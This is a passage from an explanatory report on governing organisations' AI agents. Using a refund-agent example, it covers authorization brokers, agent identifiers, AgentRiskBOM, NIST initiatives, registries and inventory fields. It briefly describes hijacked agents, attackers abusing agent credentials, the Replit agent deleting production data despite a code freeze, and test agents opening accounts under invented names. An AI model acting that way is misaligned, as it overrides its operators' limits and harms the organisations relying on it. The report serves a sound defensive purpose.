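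A related problem arises when a request to the payment service times out, because the refund may or may not have gone through. Conventional software sends the same request again with the same identifier, and the service ignores the duplicate. An agent may instead split the refund into two payments of £20 or use a different tool, so the identifiers no longer match. Withdrawing permission stops the retry but does not show whether the first attempt succeeded. Until the service confirms the outcome, the department should count the £40 as spent.

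Some calls also give an agent new ways to act. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, consider an agent with permission to spend $20 on one rented computer that can only read data. The payment, order and receipt are correct, so every check on the purchase passes, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential that gives the agent far more access than anyone intended. Price limits do not help when the resource is free, as when an agent allowed only one helper enrols four at no charge. The credential may also keep working after a refund.

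They propose that a broker hold each new resource until three steps are complete:

1. The broker quarantines what the provider returned, so the agent cannot use it yet.
2. It asks the provider what the resource can actually do, and does not rely on what the agent ordered.
3. It compares those abilities, together with everything the agent already holds, with the limits on the task. If they fit, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, which checks each later use.

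Amazon's cloud already requires one permission to start a computer and another to attach a role to it, but that rule covers only Amazon's service. In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 staged cases with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start request. The researchers prepared these cases in advance, so the results don't show whether the rules would stop an agent that looks for ways around them. AISI's agents, which opened accounts under invented names, had unrestricted internet access and could have avoided such a broker.

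### What each check depends on

Zhou and Zhang's survey, from November 2026, sets out the conditions on which different kinds of check rely. For the refund deployment they amount to the following:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Policy on each call | The rules match what the department wants, the tools do what their descriptions state, and only someone entitled to widen the policy can do so |
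| Limits derived from the task | The text behind them is trustworthy and really gives the agent authority |
| Tracking data | The labels are right at the source, the system follows every way one value can affect another, and the rules for exceptions are sound |
| Approval | The user's stated or predicted preferences cover the case, or the user supplies the missing decision |
| Shared limits and withdrawn permission | All the agents and services work from the same current record |

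The condition about tools is easy to overlook, because a tool can change while its name and arguments stay the same. If the mail tool starts sending copies of messages to an outside analytics company, a policy that checks only its arguments will still approve the same calls.

A correct policy can also fail because the service that carries out the action doesn't enforce its limits. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the system turns it into a general credential for sending mail, which the mail service accepts for any message to any recipient. A department that limits refunds to £40 at its enforcement point has the same problem if an agent can reach the payment service without going through that point.

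### Fixed rules and judgement

The case for fixed rules outside the model is that they still work after an attack on the model succeeds. Dantuluri and Sundi hold that a system is not secure if its security depends on the model not being hijacked. A rule that compares two numbers gives the same result whatever argument a hijacked refund agent produces. A reviewer can also read the rule before anyone relies on it.

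Rules fail on requests that nobody foresaw. Suppose the kettle leaked and damaged the customer's worktop, and the customer asks for £15 towards the repair. Alice would probably pay. A rule limiting refunds to the purchase price would block the payment, whereas a model could base its decision on the photograph, the customer's history and the small sum. The same flexibility would also help a customer who invented the damage. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about unverifiable claims applies to any approver, human or machine, who sees only the customer's account, so judgement is most useful when the approver can check that account against other information.

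A department can use rules to limit how much a mistaken judgement costs. Progent supports this by letting an organisation write general policies that no task-specific rule can override. The department could require every refund to go to the card that paid for the order, and send any refund above the purchase price to a manager. The model would decide which refunds to make within those limits. If a stranger's email then hijacked the refund agent, the agent could at worst refund customers for goods they had kept. The department would lose some money, but none of it would go to the stranger. The request for £15 would go to Alice, who would get few enough such requests to read each one.

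## 2024 to 2026: from lists of agents to records of what they may do

The department can set these limits only for agents it knows about, and to choose the limits well it needs to know what each agent can already do. In 2024, researchers began to propose records for agents. The early proposals were mainly for outsiders, such as regulators and the companies whose services agents use. Records for the organisation that runs the agents mostly came in 2026.

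### What outsiders would want to know

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to give governments and the public better information about where, why and how people use agents, and who uses them. These are identifiers attached to an agent's requests and other outputs, monitoring while the agent acts, and logs for later investigation. The company that runs the agent for its users would do most of the work, because it can already see all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

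An identifier could lead to a longer description, which they called an agent card. A2A later used the same name for a document that advertises an agent's skills and login methods. Their appendix lists 17 items a card might contain. Some concern the underlying system, such as earlier incidents. Others concern the particular agent, including its goal, its tools, how long it will run, and whether a person or another agent created it. The rest cover the people and companies involved. Permissions are one of the 17 items, and the only example given is whether the agent has administrator rights on a computer.

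The card's main purpose was to help someone find the responsible party. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier in the transactions to a card, then ask the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the identifier further in *IDs for AI Systems*, assigning each ID to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A refund agent that handled forty tickets in separate sessions would therefore have forty IDs. Each ID would also link its instance to the one that created it and to any instances it created.

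In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the police might be able to do this with internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. They expected governments and service providers to create demand for IDs. For example, a bank could require an ID for large payments, and a website could slow down requests from agents without one.

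An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures offer some protection, but they do not ensure that an ID's contents are accurate. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model.

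They suggested that a first version include a description of the system, a database of its incidents, and links to related instances, but they left out permissions. That is reasonable if the reader is a stranger who has to decide whether to deal with an agent and whom to contact if something goes wrong. But Alice's department could not learn from such a record that its refund agent can pay out on any of 200 accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) set the minimum even lower, requiring only a unique identifier for the instance.

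Both papers from 2024 contain cautions about putting these ideas into practice. Records of what agents do can reveal a great deal about the agents' users, and people who run agents on their own hardware could avoid the scheme.

### Why a list of components is not enough

Companies already had a precedent for a more technical record in the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages that make up a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that uses that package. AI bills of materials extend the list to models, datasets and training settings.

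Suppose the department runs two copies of the refund agent, one for testing and one for real customers. Both use the same model, framework and payment library, so their bills of materials are identical. But the test copy holds a key that can refund one dummy account, and the other holds a key that can refund all 200. Neither kind of bill was designed to describe these credentials.

Several proposals in 2026 tried to fill this gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an Agent Bill of Materials that adds the model's weights, its standing instructions, its initial memory and the MCP servers it uses. A minimal entry for a server would list its permissions, such as reading one folder and writing to another. The survey presents the Agent Bill of Materials as a concept and offers no software to produce one.

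*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) goes further for skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. The paper's software generates a bill of materials that records each skill's version, declared permissions, dependencies, trust score and known flaws. It uses an existing format, CycloneDX, so a company can load the bill into tools it already has. However, the listed permissions are those the skill declares, and a malicious skill's author has good reason to declare too few.

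*AgentFlow* (2026) derives the record from an agent's source code instead. It argues that a bill for agents must show relationships as well as parts: which agents can call which tools, which tools use which resources, and which checks protect the most consequential actions. These relationships are close to the arrows needed to calculate reach, but source code cannot supply all of those arrows. The line that calls the payment service is the same whether its key covers one account or 200, and the code may not show whether the refund agent's model will follow instructions from the mail agent.

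Any bill of materials also goes out of date. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) criticises existing bills as static and proposes using agents to update them with information from running systems. This would mean giving more agents access to the systems the bills describe.

### AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, designed a record whose main subject is what an agent may do. It refers to existing bills for software and models instead of repeating them. Its fields fall into ten groups:

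| Group | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, and importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version, and where it runs |
| Instructions | A fingerprint of the standing instructions, and who may change them |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, and level of risk |
| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, and how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum number of steps, network access, and isolation |
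| Autonomy and authority | What the agent may do alone, what needs approval, and how to stop it |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, and how identity passes between agents |
| Audit | Which logs exist for instructions, tool calls, approvals, and memory |
| Origin of the record | Who or what produced it, when, and with what signature |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the instructions. It lets a reviewer check whether the instructions have changed without seeing their text. An organisation can also mark a field as unknown, which is more useful to a reviewer than a guess.

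Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source projects, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands, the document assistant PrivateGPT, and the frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen. All 13 records fitted the format, and for every type of agent, on average more than three-quarters of the fields in each group were complete. This suggests the format suits quite different designs. The results are weaker evidence that a company could complete the record, because these are published projects, not deployments with real customers and keys.

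Next, they compared AgentRiskBOM with earlier formats, including machine-learning bills of materials (ML-BOMs), on 16 dimensions. Each format scored one point for full coverage of a dimension and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and the others scored between 1 and 2. Dividing the dimensions into two groups shows where the difference comes from:

| Format | Software, models and datasets (3 dimensions) | Agents' authority and oversight (13 dimensions) | Total |
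|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AI-BOM | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ML-BOM | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 1.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 dimensions, and 13 of them describe what they built their format to record. Two of those 13, a comparison of versions and a score for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, are functions of their software more than facts about an agent. More questions about licences or training data would have narrowed the gap between their format and the older ones. The zeros mean only that the older formats have no standard place for the information. The skills bill described above, for example, records permissions in a CycloneDX document. The basic finding is still sound, because an SBOM alone does not show what an agent's credentials allow.

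The third test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as an agent with an overly broad credential or one that sends email without approval. A risk counted as visible if the record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice it. By this measure, AgentRiskBOM made all the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a record like an SBOM and 20.9% for one like an AI-BOM. The test did not check whether reviewers could find the risks, and the perfect score was nearly guaranteed because the same researchers decided which fields each risk required and which fields the format would have.

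For the fourth test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 random changes to the records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or turning off a log. Their software detected all 33 and classified each correctly. A program that compares two structured files should be able to do this, and they present the result only as a check on declared changes. If a developer replaces the refund agent's key with one that has broader permissions and nobody edits the record, the software won't detect the change. The method would work better if the department generated the record from its authorization server, where the change takes effect.

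The software also gives each agent a risk score out of 100, based on its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its contact with outside systems, its memory and the weakness of its controls. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, and the mean was 53.5. Seven of the 13 agents had both high autonomy and high-risk tools. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again with a different formula, the two rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but only six of the 13 agents got the same risk label. A department could use such a score to decide which agent to review first, but it should not automatically block every agent labelled "high", because the label depends heavily on the formula.

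Many of the projects could take consequential actions without leaving enough evidence to explain them afterwards. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for how well their logs and other records would support an investigation, and agents that answer questions from documents averaged 21.0.

None of these tests measured whether organisations that keep the record have fewer incidents, or even whether reviewers make better decisions with it. The record can include what went wrong at Replit, with the right to delete production data in the group on tools and the missing approval step in the group on autonomy. Someone would still have had to enter both correctly and act on them. The record does not cover undiscovered flaws like the one behind EchoLeak.

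### What official bodies ask for

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done much of the official work on agents' identities. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that a centre within NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative's aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity.

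NIST's cybersecurity centre had opened a related project twelve days earlier. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions. They asked which facts are essential to an agent's identity and whether those facts should stay fixed or change with each task. They also asked how an organisation can apply least privilege to an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict, and how it can link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. They proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. They also listed SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems at once, which could help a company remove a retired agent from all of them.

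The project covers agents inside organisations and, for now, excludes those from untrusted outside sources. It could therefore help Alice's department manage its own four agents, but it would not have helped Services Australia identify OpenAI's.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST drew on them for *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August on the mistakes organisations were repeating with agents. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns that employees often run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which makes a central record hard to keep. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

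In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. NCCoE's agent project is at an earlier stage. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments but no draft of the project description. The project will eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples.

Industry groups have moved faster. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of the main security risks of agents, including the abuse of identities and privileges. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published in March, gives guidance specifically on agents' identities and privileges.

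None of these texts requires a private company to keep a record of its agents. But a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract, and a regulator can refer to it when judging whether a company took reasonable care. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* cites its documentation requirements as a reason to produce bills of materials. However, those requirements will not apply before December 2027, and they concern high-risk systems, which probably do not include an agent that issues refunds for kettles.

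Governments face the same problem with their own agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for agents. He said the government did not yet have a unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### How complete a register can be

Survey figures suggest that many organisations would struggle to compile a reliable register. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Many also run their agents on shared API keys, so it is doubtful that most could count their agents from their logs. The 68% figure does not measure how many organisations keep a register, and it relies on organisations' own reports, which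 may miss agents that staff don't know about.

The method of counting could change the answer considerably. An administrator who counts API keys will find one agent if Alice's four agents share a key, and will miss the agent that Ben runs on his laptop under his own account. A manager could then truthfully report in a survey that the department keeps an inventory, although the inventory has one entry and the department has five agents.

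*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that organisations must search for agents rather than wait for people to register them. A register that depends on people adding their own agents covers "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". An agent may also exist for only a single task, and if a person has to approve each entry, staff will either skip the step or run the agent somewhere the rule does not apply.

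This is a good argument against relying on a form, but searching also has limits. A scan of the company's network may show that Ben's laptop is contacting a model provider, but it will not show why he set up the agent or which of his permissions he meant it to use. An organisation therefore needs a person to explain the agent as well as a search to find it.

### Registries built into commercial platforms

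Large platforms have begun to offer their own registries. According to NIST's August post, many technology vendors are building systems that combine a register of agents with credentials, delegation and policies. A registry connected to the login system has an important advantage over a spreadsheet, because the platform can create the entry when it issues an agent's credential.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes how one such registry works in Amazon's AgentCore service. A coordinator agent searches the registry for a skill, such as checking compliance with employment law. The registry returns each matching agent's name, capabilities, test scores, address and status. Developers can mark an agent as draft, published or deprecated, and only published agents appear in the results.

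The paper regards this as enforcement and not just advice, which is true for a coordinator agent that finds its sub-agents by searching. But hiding a retired agent from search does not stop another agent that saved its address from trying to call it, and the retired agent's own credentials keep working until somebody cancels them. The listed capabilities are also of limited use to someone reviewing access, because "issues refunds" describes a skill without specifying whether the agent can refund one account or 200.

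Other registries focus on proving who owns an agent. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry that makes an applicant prove control of a web domain before it lists the agent, then ties the agent's name and version to a public key. Searches leave out agents that have expired or cannot authenticate strongly enough. The researchers tried registration and discovery on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. Such a registry could help the department confirm that a refund agent belongs to the payments company. A signed agent card cannot confirm this by itself if the department does not know whose key to trust.

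A registry entry still gives no right to act. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a system of agents that investigate faults in large computer infrastructure, states that being in the system's registry establishes "identity and review history, not correctness or authorization". The agents search the registry for approved tools and procedures, and separate code determines which tools each agent may use.

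## December 2026: what an inventory record should contain

No single standard sets out what an organisation should record about its agents, as the industry group NHIMG acknowledges in its glossary. The closest drafts extend SCIM, the account-management standard. Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, give an agent's entry five attributes: a display name, a unique identifier, a description, whether the agent is active, and its owners. An agent can also join groups that carry access rights, but no attribute holds its credentials or lists what it may do. This draft expires on 7 December 2026. An earlier proposal, Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), has already expired. Another draft, the IETF's *SCIM Agent Governance* (2026), adds a class of autonomy and the dates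 between which an agent may operate, but excludes authorization and credential management from its scope.

Other lists include more fields. Sullivan reports in *What is an agent inventory?* that the Cloud Security Alliance asks for the agent's identity, its delegated permissions, its tools and data sources, its human owner and the business process it supports. NHIMG adds which programs may call the agent and which secrets it uses. Dutta and Moharir include approvals and logs in AgentRiskBOM. A useful record must combine these lists, and the failures of 2025 and 2026 help show which fields are worth recording.

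### Who owns the agent, and whose identity it uses

The owner is the person who can explain why the agent exists and decide whether to switch it off. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security vendor Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but kept their access. Tal Baron, the vendor's chief executive, said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 idle days do not prove neglect, but 44% had not run for 180 days, which is too long to be explained by a quarterly schedule.

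The record should name a person as the agent's owner. In Wahl and colleagues' draft, the field is optional, and an owner can be a group or another agent. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), would make the business leader who approved the agent responsible for its results, and the head of security responsible for what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. The refund agent would then have two owners, because Alice can judge whether a refund was right but may not know how to cancel a token.

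IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes* also recommends giving each agent a permanent identifier and never reusing it. If a new agent took a retired agent's identifier, it might inherit permissions that somebody forgot to delete, and an auditor could confuse the two agents in old logs.

The record should state whether the agent presents a user's identity, its own, or both. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends giving each agent its own keys. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Sullivan notes that the same software may sometimes work for a person and sometimes run unattended, so this field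 may need more than one entry.

### How each connection is authenticated, and where credentials are kept

An agent both receives and makes requests, and each connection can use a different login. For incoming requests, the record should state how callers prove who they are. In Arrakis's data, 22.9% of agents had at least one unsecured trigger, a way to start the agent without a reliable check on the request. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that accepted unsigned requests. A reviewer who looked only at the services an agent logs in to would miss these triggers.

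For outgoing requests, the record should state how the agent proves its identity and how it checks the other side's. Without that check, an attacker could use a false agent card to divert Alice's refunds. The joint guidance recommends mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, for every call an agent makes to another agent or a service.

The record should list each credential's type, where the program stores it and when it expires. Pogorelec reports that 19% of the agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configuration, where anyone who could read the settings could copy them. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) recommends inventorying credentials before an agent acts on its own. The longest-lasting credential's expiry date is the one that matters, so an entry for Drift that listed its access tokens but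 not its refresh tokens would have understated the risk.

### What the agent may do, and what enforces the limits

The entry for permitted actions should name each action, the resources it covers, and any limits on amount or payee. If the agent receives a narrow token for each task, the entry should give what one token allows and what all the tokens the agent can request allow together. For example, the refund agent may pay on only one account per ticket, but over a year it could pay on all 200.

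The record should list an agent's permitted actions, which many organisations neglect to define. Zorz describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only a quarter chose defining these actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Nandakumara says it is hard to predict what a new agent will need, so organisations put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, which rarely happens.

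To work out an agent's reach, a reviewer needs to know its permissions, who may call it, which agents and tools it may call, and whose text it reads.

For each limit, the record should name the component that enforces it. At Replit, the entry for the code freeze would have been "the model's instructions", which would have shown that nothing outside the model would prevent a deletion. The timing of the check also matters. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can therefore use account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

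### Approval, revocation and logs

Some actions fall within an agent's permissions but still need a person's approval. In an example from the joint guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write to the whole file system, so it does both. The record should list which actions need approval, who gives it, and where the request appears. According to the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

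Shutting an agent down usually takes several steps, and the record should list who can carry them out. Identra's *What is an AI agent registry?* warns that deleting an agent's catalogue entry leaves its credentials and scheduled runs untouched. Setting "active" to false under Wahl and colleagues' draft may not be enough either, because the meaning of that attribute depends on the service. The department should test the whole procedure and record how long it took.

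The logging field states which events the system records, how long it keeps the records and who can alter them. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. OpenAI could document the Medicare intrusion weeks later because it had kept records of its test runs.

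### The refund agent's record

Suppose that by December the department has moved its refund tool to an MCP server called the payment server, which holds the key to an outside payment service. All agents' calls to it pass through the department's enforcement point. The complete record for the refund agent could be as follows:

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | support-refund-live | Inventory system |
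| Purpose | Refund orders that the warehouse has marked as returned | Alice |
| Owners | Alice for the refunds; the head of security for the limits | Alice and the head of security |
| Approval and review | Approved 3 November 2026; next review 3 February 2027 | Head of security |
| Last used | 4 December 2026 | Enforcement point's log |
| Identity | Its own, with the user's name also in each token | Authorization server |
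| How callers authenticate | Mutual TLS and a token issued for this agent | Agent's server settings |
| Login at the payment server | Bound token; the agent checks the server's certificate | Authorization server |
| Login at the model provider | API key shared by all four agents; separate keys due by 31 January 2027 | Secrets store |
| Credentials | Private key in the program's memory, replaced hourly; token expires after ten minutes; model key in the secrets store, expires 31 January 2027; no refresh token | Authorization server and secrets store |
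| Permitted actions | Issue a refund on the account named in the token, up to the purchase price, to the card that paid; any of 200 accounts across all tokens | Enforcement point's policy |
| Who may call it | Coordinator agent only | Agent's server settings |
| What it may call | Payment server and model provider; no other agents | Enforcement point's policy |
| Outside text it reads | Customers' messages, passed on by the coordinator agent | Developer |
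| What enforces the limits | The enforcement point, which checks account, amount and payee on every call | Developer |
| Actions that need approval | Any refund above the purchase price; Alice approves it on a page that no model can write to | Enforcement point's policy |
| How to stop it | The security duty officer disables its identity, blocks its tokens and cancels queued refunds; tested 12 November 2026, took 40 seconds | Head of security |
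| Logs | Ticket, account, amount, payee, chain of delegations, decision and approver; kept for two years; no agent can alter them | Logging system |

The shared model key is a fault, and including it makes the record more useful. A thief who copied the key could not issue refunds but could run up the department's bill. The record gives the key's type, location and expiry date, but not the key itself.

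### Separate records for agents and tool servers

The payment server needs its own record because several agents use it and they belong to different people. Its record has an owner, a list of tools, the way it authenticates callers, and a description of the payment key behind it. That key can refund any payment, with no limit on the amount. If every agent's record contained its own copy of this information, someone would have to correct all the copies whenever the key changed. With links, each agent's record points to the server's, and the server's record lists its permitted callers:

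| Caller | What it may do at the payment server | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Issue refunds | Alice |
| Test copy of the refund agent | Issue refunds on one dummy account | Developer |
| Month-end agent | List payments | Finance director |

According to Sullivan, Microsoft's Agent 365 keeps agents' tools and MCP servers in one registry, whereas Speakeasy, where Sullivan works, keeps agents and servers in separate inventories. Sullivan argues that a single type of record fails during an incident, when responders need to know which agents a compromised server has affected. This is a good argument for separate, linked records, but one database could hold both kinds.

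Suppose an attacker takes over the payment server. The links let the department find the exposed agents as follows:

1. The server's record shows that it holds the payment key. The attacker can use that key directly at the payment service, where the department's enforcement point checks nothing, so cancelling it comes first.
2. The list of callers gives three agents. The refund agent's record shows a bound token, which the attacker cannot use elsewhere. The month-end agent's record shows a fixed API key that also works at a finance reporting server, so the finance director has to replace it.
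3. All three agents may have read false or malicious replies from the server. The refund agent reports to the coordinator agent, which directs the mail and records agents. If the coordinator agent follows instructions in those reports, all six agents are exposed.

Alice's own records would not have led her to the month-end agent.

To find who can cause a refund, the department follows the links in the other direction. The payment server accepts refund requests from the refund agent and, for the dummy account only, from that agent's test copy. The refund agent accepts work from the coordinator agent, whose record lists all support staff, including Ben, as permitted callers. Ben can therefore start the chain, but the token names both the agent and the person who made the request, so the enforcement point refuses Ben's request, because he has no permission to issue refunds, and allows Alice's.

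Only one agent is listed as having permission to refund real accounts, but customers can also cause refunds through their messages. They can do so only on their own accounts, up to the purchase price, and to the card used for the purchase. People who can change the enforcement point's policy or read the payment key could cause any refund. This is the same kind of indirect access that Saltzer and Schroeder traced for O'Hara in 1975.

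### Comparing what was declared, granted and used

A complete record can still be wrong, so the department can check for errors by comparing three lists: the actions declared in the record, the actions that the identity systems and enforcement point currently allow, and the agent's past actions recorded in the logs. The joint guidance recommends a similar check, in which an organisation periodically compares its registry with the agents actually running.

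The declared list must not update automatically. If the inventory copied new permissions from the authorization server every night, the first two lists would match after each copy, and a developer's unauthorised change would look approved. The systems can fill in the first version, but once Alice and the head of security approve it, it should stay fixed until they approve another.

An action can be missing from one or two of the lists in six ways. The examples below involve the records, mail and refund agents:

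| Declared | Granted | Used | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The records agent may change records but has not done so for 90 days | Ask Alice whether it still needs to |
| Yes | No | No | The mail agent's record still lists sending mail, which an administrator blocked in October | Correct the record or restore the permission |
| Yes | No | Yes | The records agent reads records as intended, but with Ben's token, which a developer pasted into its settings | Cancel the token and give the agent its own |
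| No | Yes | No | A developer let the refund agent change records during a test and forgot to remove the permission | Remove it |
| No | Yes | Yes | A developer let the mail agent read records to speed up replies, and it has read 60 | Suspend the permission until someone reviews it |
| No | No | Yes | The mail agent has issued three refunds with an old payment key that all four agents once shared | Cancel the key and investigate a possible breach |

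The last case is the most serious, and the department would miss it if it looked only at its own systems. The authorization server has no record of the old key, and the refunds, which did not pass through the enforcement point, appear only in the payment service's log. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems so that an organisation can check an agent's reports against other evidence.

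Unused access is not always excessive. If the refund agent has paid refunds on 63 accounts in 90 days, the other 137 may belong to customers who returned nothing, and the next ticket could come from any of them. The comparison works better for kinds of action than for individual accounts. It also has to include the enforcement point's policy, because an authorization server may record only "refunds: write". Without the policy, a correctly limited agent would appear to have far more access than the inventory record allows.

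The comparison cannot catch misuse that stays within the limits, such as a £40 refund for a kettle that the warehouse mistakenly marked as returned.

### Changes that should trigger a review

An agent can gain authority while its model and code stay the same. Dutta and Moharir call this authority drift. Their examples include a new tool that can write data, a credential with a broader scope, memory that persists between tasks, contact with outside systems, and weaker approval rules. Identra gives the example of a purchasing agent that receives a tool for changing suppliers' payment details, a change that should trigger a review before anyone uses the tool in live work.

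If Alice leaves, someone has to take over the refund agent or retire it. Switching the agent to a cheaper model may make it easier to hijack, as Mellafe Zuvic's tests suggest, even though its permissions stay the same. A change to its instructions, logging or list of callers should also prompt a review.

The department could let changes that reduce access take effect immediately and require approval only for those that widen it, as Progent does with its policies. Removing an approval step or a log counts as widening access, even though it makes the record shorter.

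A change to one record can also alter the risk from another agent. If the coordinator agent starts accepting requests from the sales team, more people can try to start a refund, even though the refund agent's record stays the same. Before approving such a change, a reviewer can follow the links again and compare who could cause a refund with and without it.

### Sub-agents that last seconds, and agents run by suppliers

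The department can keep one inventory record for each type of agent instead of one for each copy. The record would state who may create copies, how many may run at once, how long each may last and the most authority each may receive. If the coordinator agent starts a new copy of the refund agent for each ticket, and each copy lasts 20 seconds, 40 tickets would otherwise create 40 records for programs that no longer exist. Each copy still needs its own identifier in the logs so that an investigator can trace a refund to the right run.

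The joint guidance recommends refusing any agent whose key is not in the registry. For copies this short-lived, the authorization server would have to add each key when a copy starts and remove it when the copy ends. The guidance would also bar agents from delegating on their own initiative without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The record should set a combined limit for all copies, because 40 copies that may each refund £100 could pay out £4,000. Any request by the coordinator agent to create a sub-agent of a type that has no record should go to a person.

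If a payments company runs the refund agent, the department cannot see most of what belongs in the record. It can still record the credentials it issued to the company, what they allow, how to cancel them without the company's help, and what its own agents will do in response to the company's replies. The company has to provide the rest, including whether it passes customers' data to other companies and how quickly it reports a breach. Dutta and Moharir suggest using their record to ask such questions before buying. If the company does not answer, the correct entry is "unknown", and the department can issue the company a narrower credential.

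The record also needs to name an owner for the agent inside the department. Nandakumara argues that an organisation remains accountable for an agent it switches on, whoever built it.

### Stale, missing and costly records

Sullivan accepts that an inventory kept by hand can fall out of date within weeks, because anyone can create an agent by editing a configuration file. Sullivan proposes collecting the information from software on employees' computers that detects agents' connections and from a gateway that records every call to a tool. Speakeasy sells such a system, but other products could supply the same information. Automatic updates suit facts such as the date an agent last ran, but they cannot show whether the agent's purpose still makes sense, so the record also needs a date for its next review.

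Undeclared agents are harder to deal with. In a survey of 235 security and IT chiefs at large companies that Sullivan cites, 92% reported incomplete visibility into their agents' identities, and 75% had found unapproved AI tools. Refusing unregistered keys gives staff a strong reason to register their agents, since an agent that uses an unregistered key will not work. But it does not stop the agent on Ben's laptop, because that agent logs in as Ben. If the department manages his laptop, software on it might detect the agent. An inventory will also not include strangers' agents, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

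Each agent's record has 18 fields, but systems that the department already runs can fill in 12 of them for the refund agent. IF4IT recommends collecting what existing platforms and identity systems hold, then completing a minimum set of fields for every agent before adding detail to any. An owner, an identity, a list of permitted actions and a way to stop the agent would be a reasonable minimum. The department could then complete the records of agents that can move money or delete data, and leave an agent that drafts meeting notes until later.

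Full records will be more useful to some firms than to others. A firm with one agent that only reads public web pages may need no more than a paragraph. The case for full records is stronger for the month-end agent, because without them the people responding to an attack on the payment server might not know the agent existed.

### The inventory as a target

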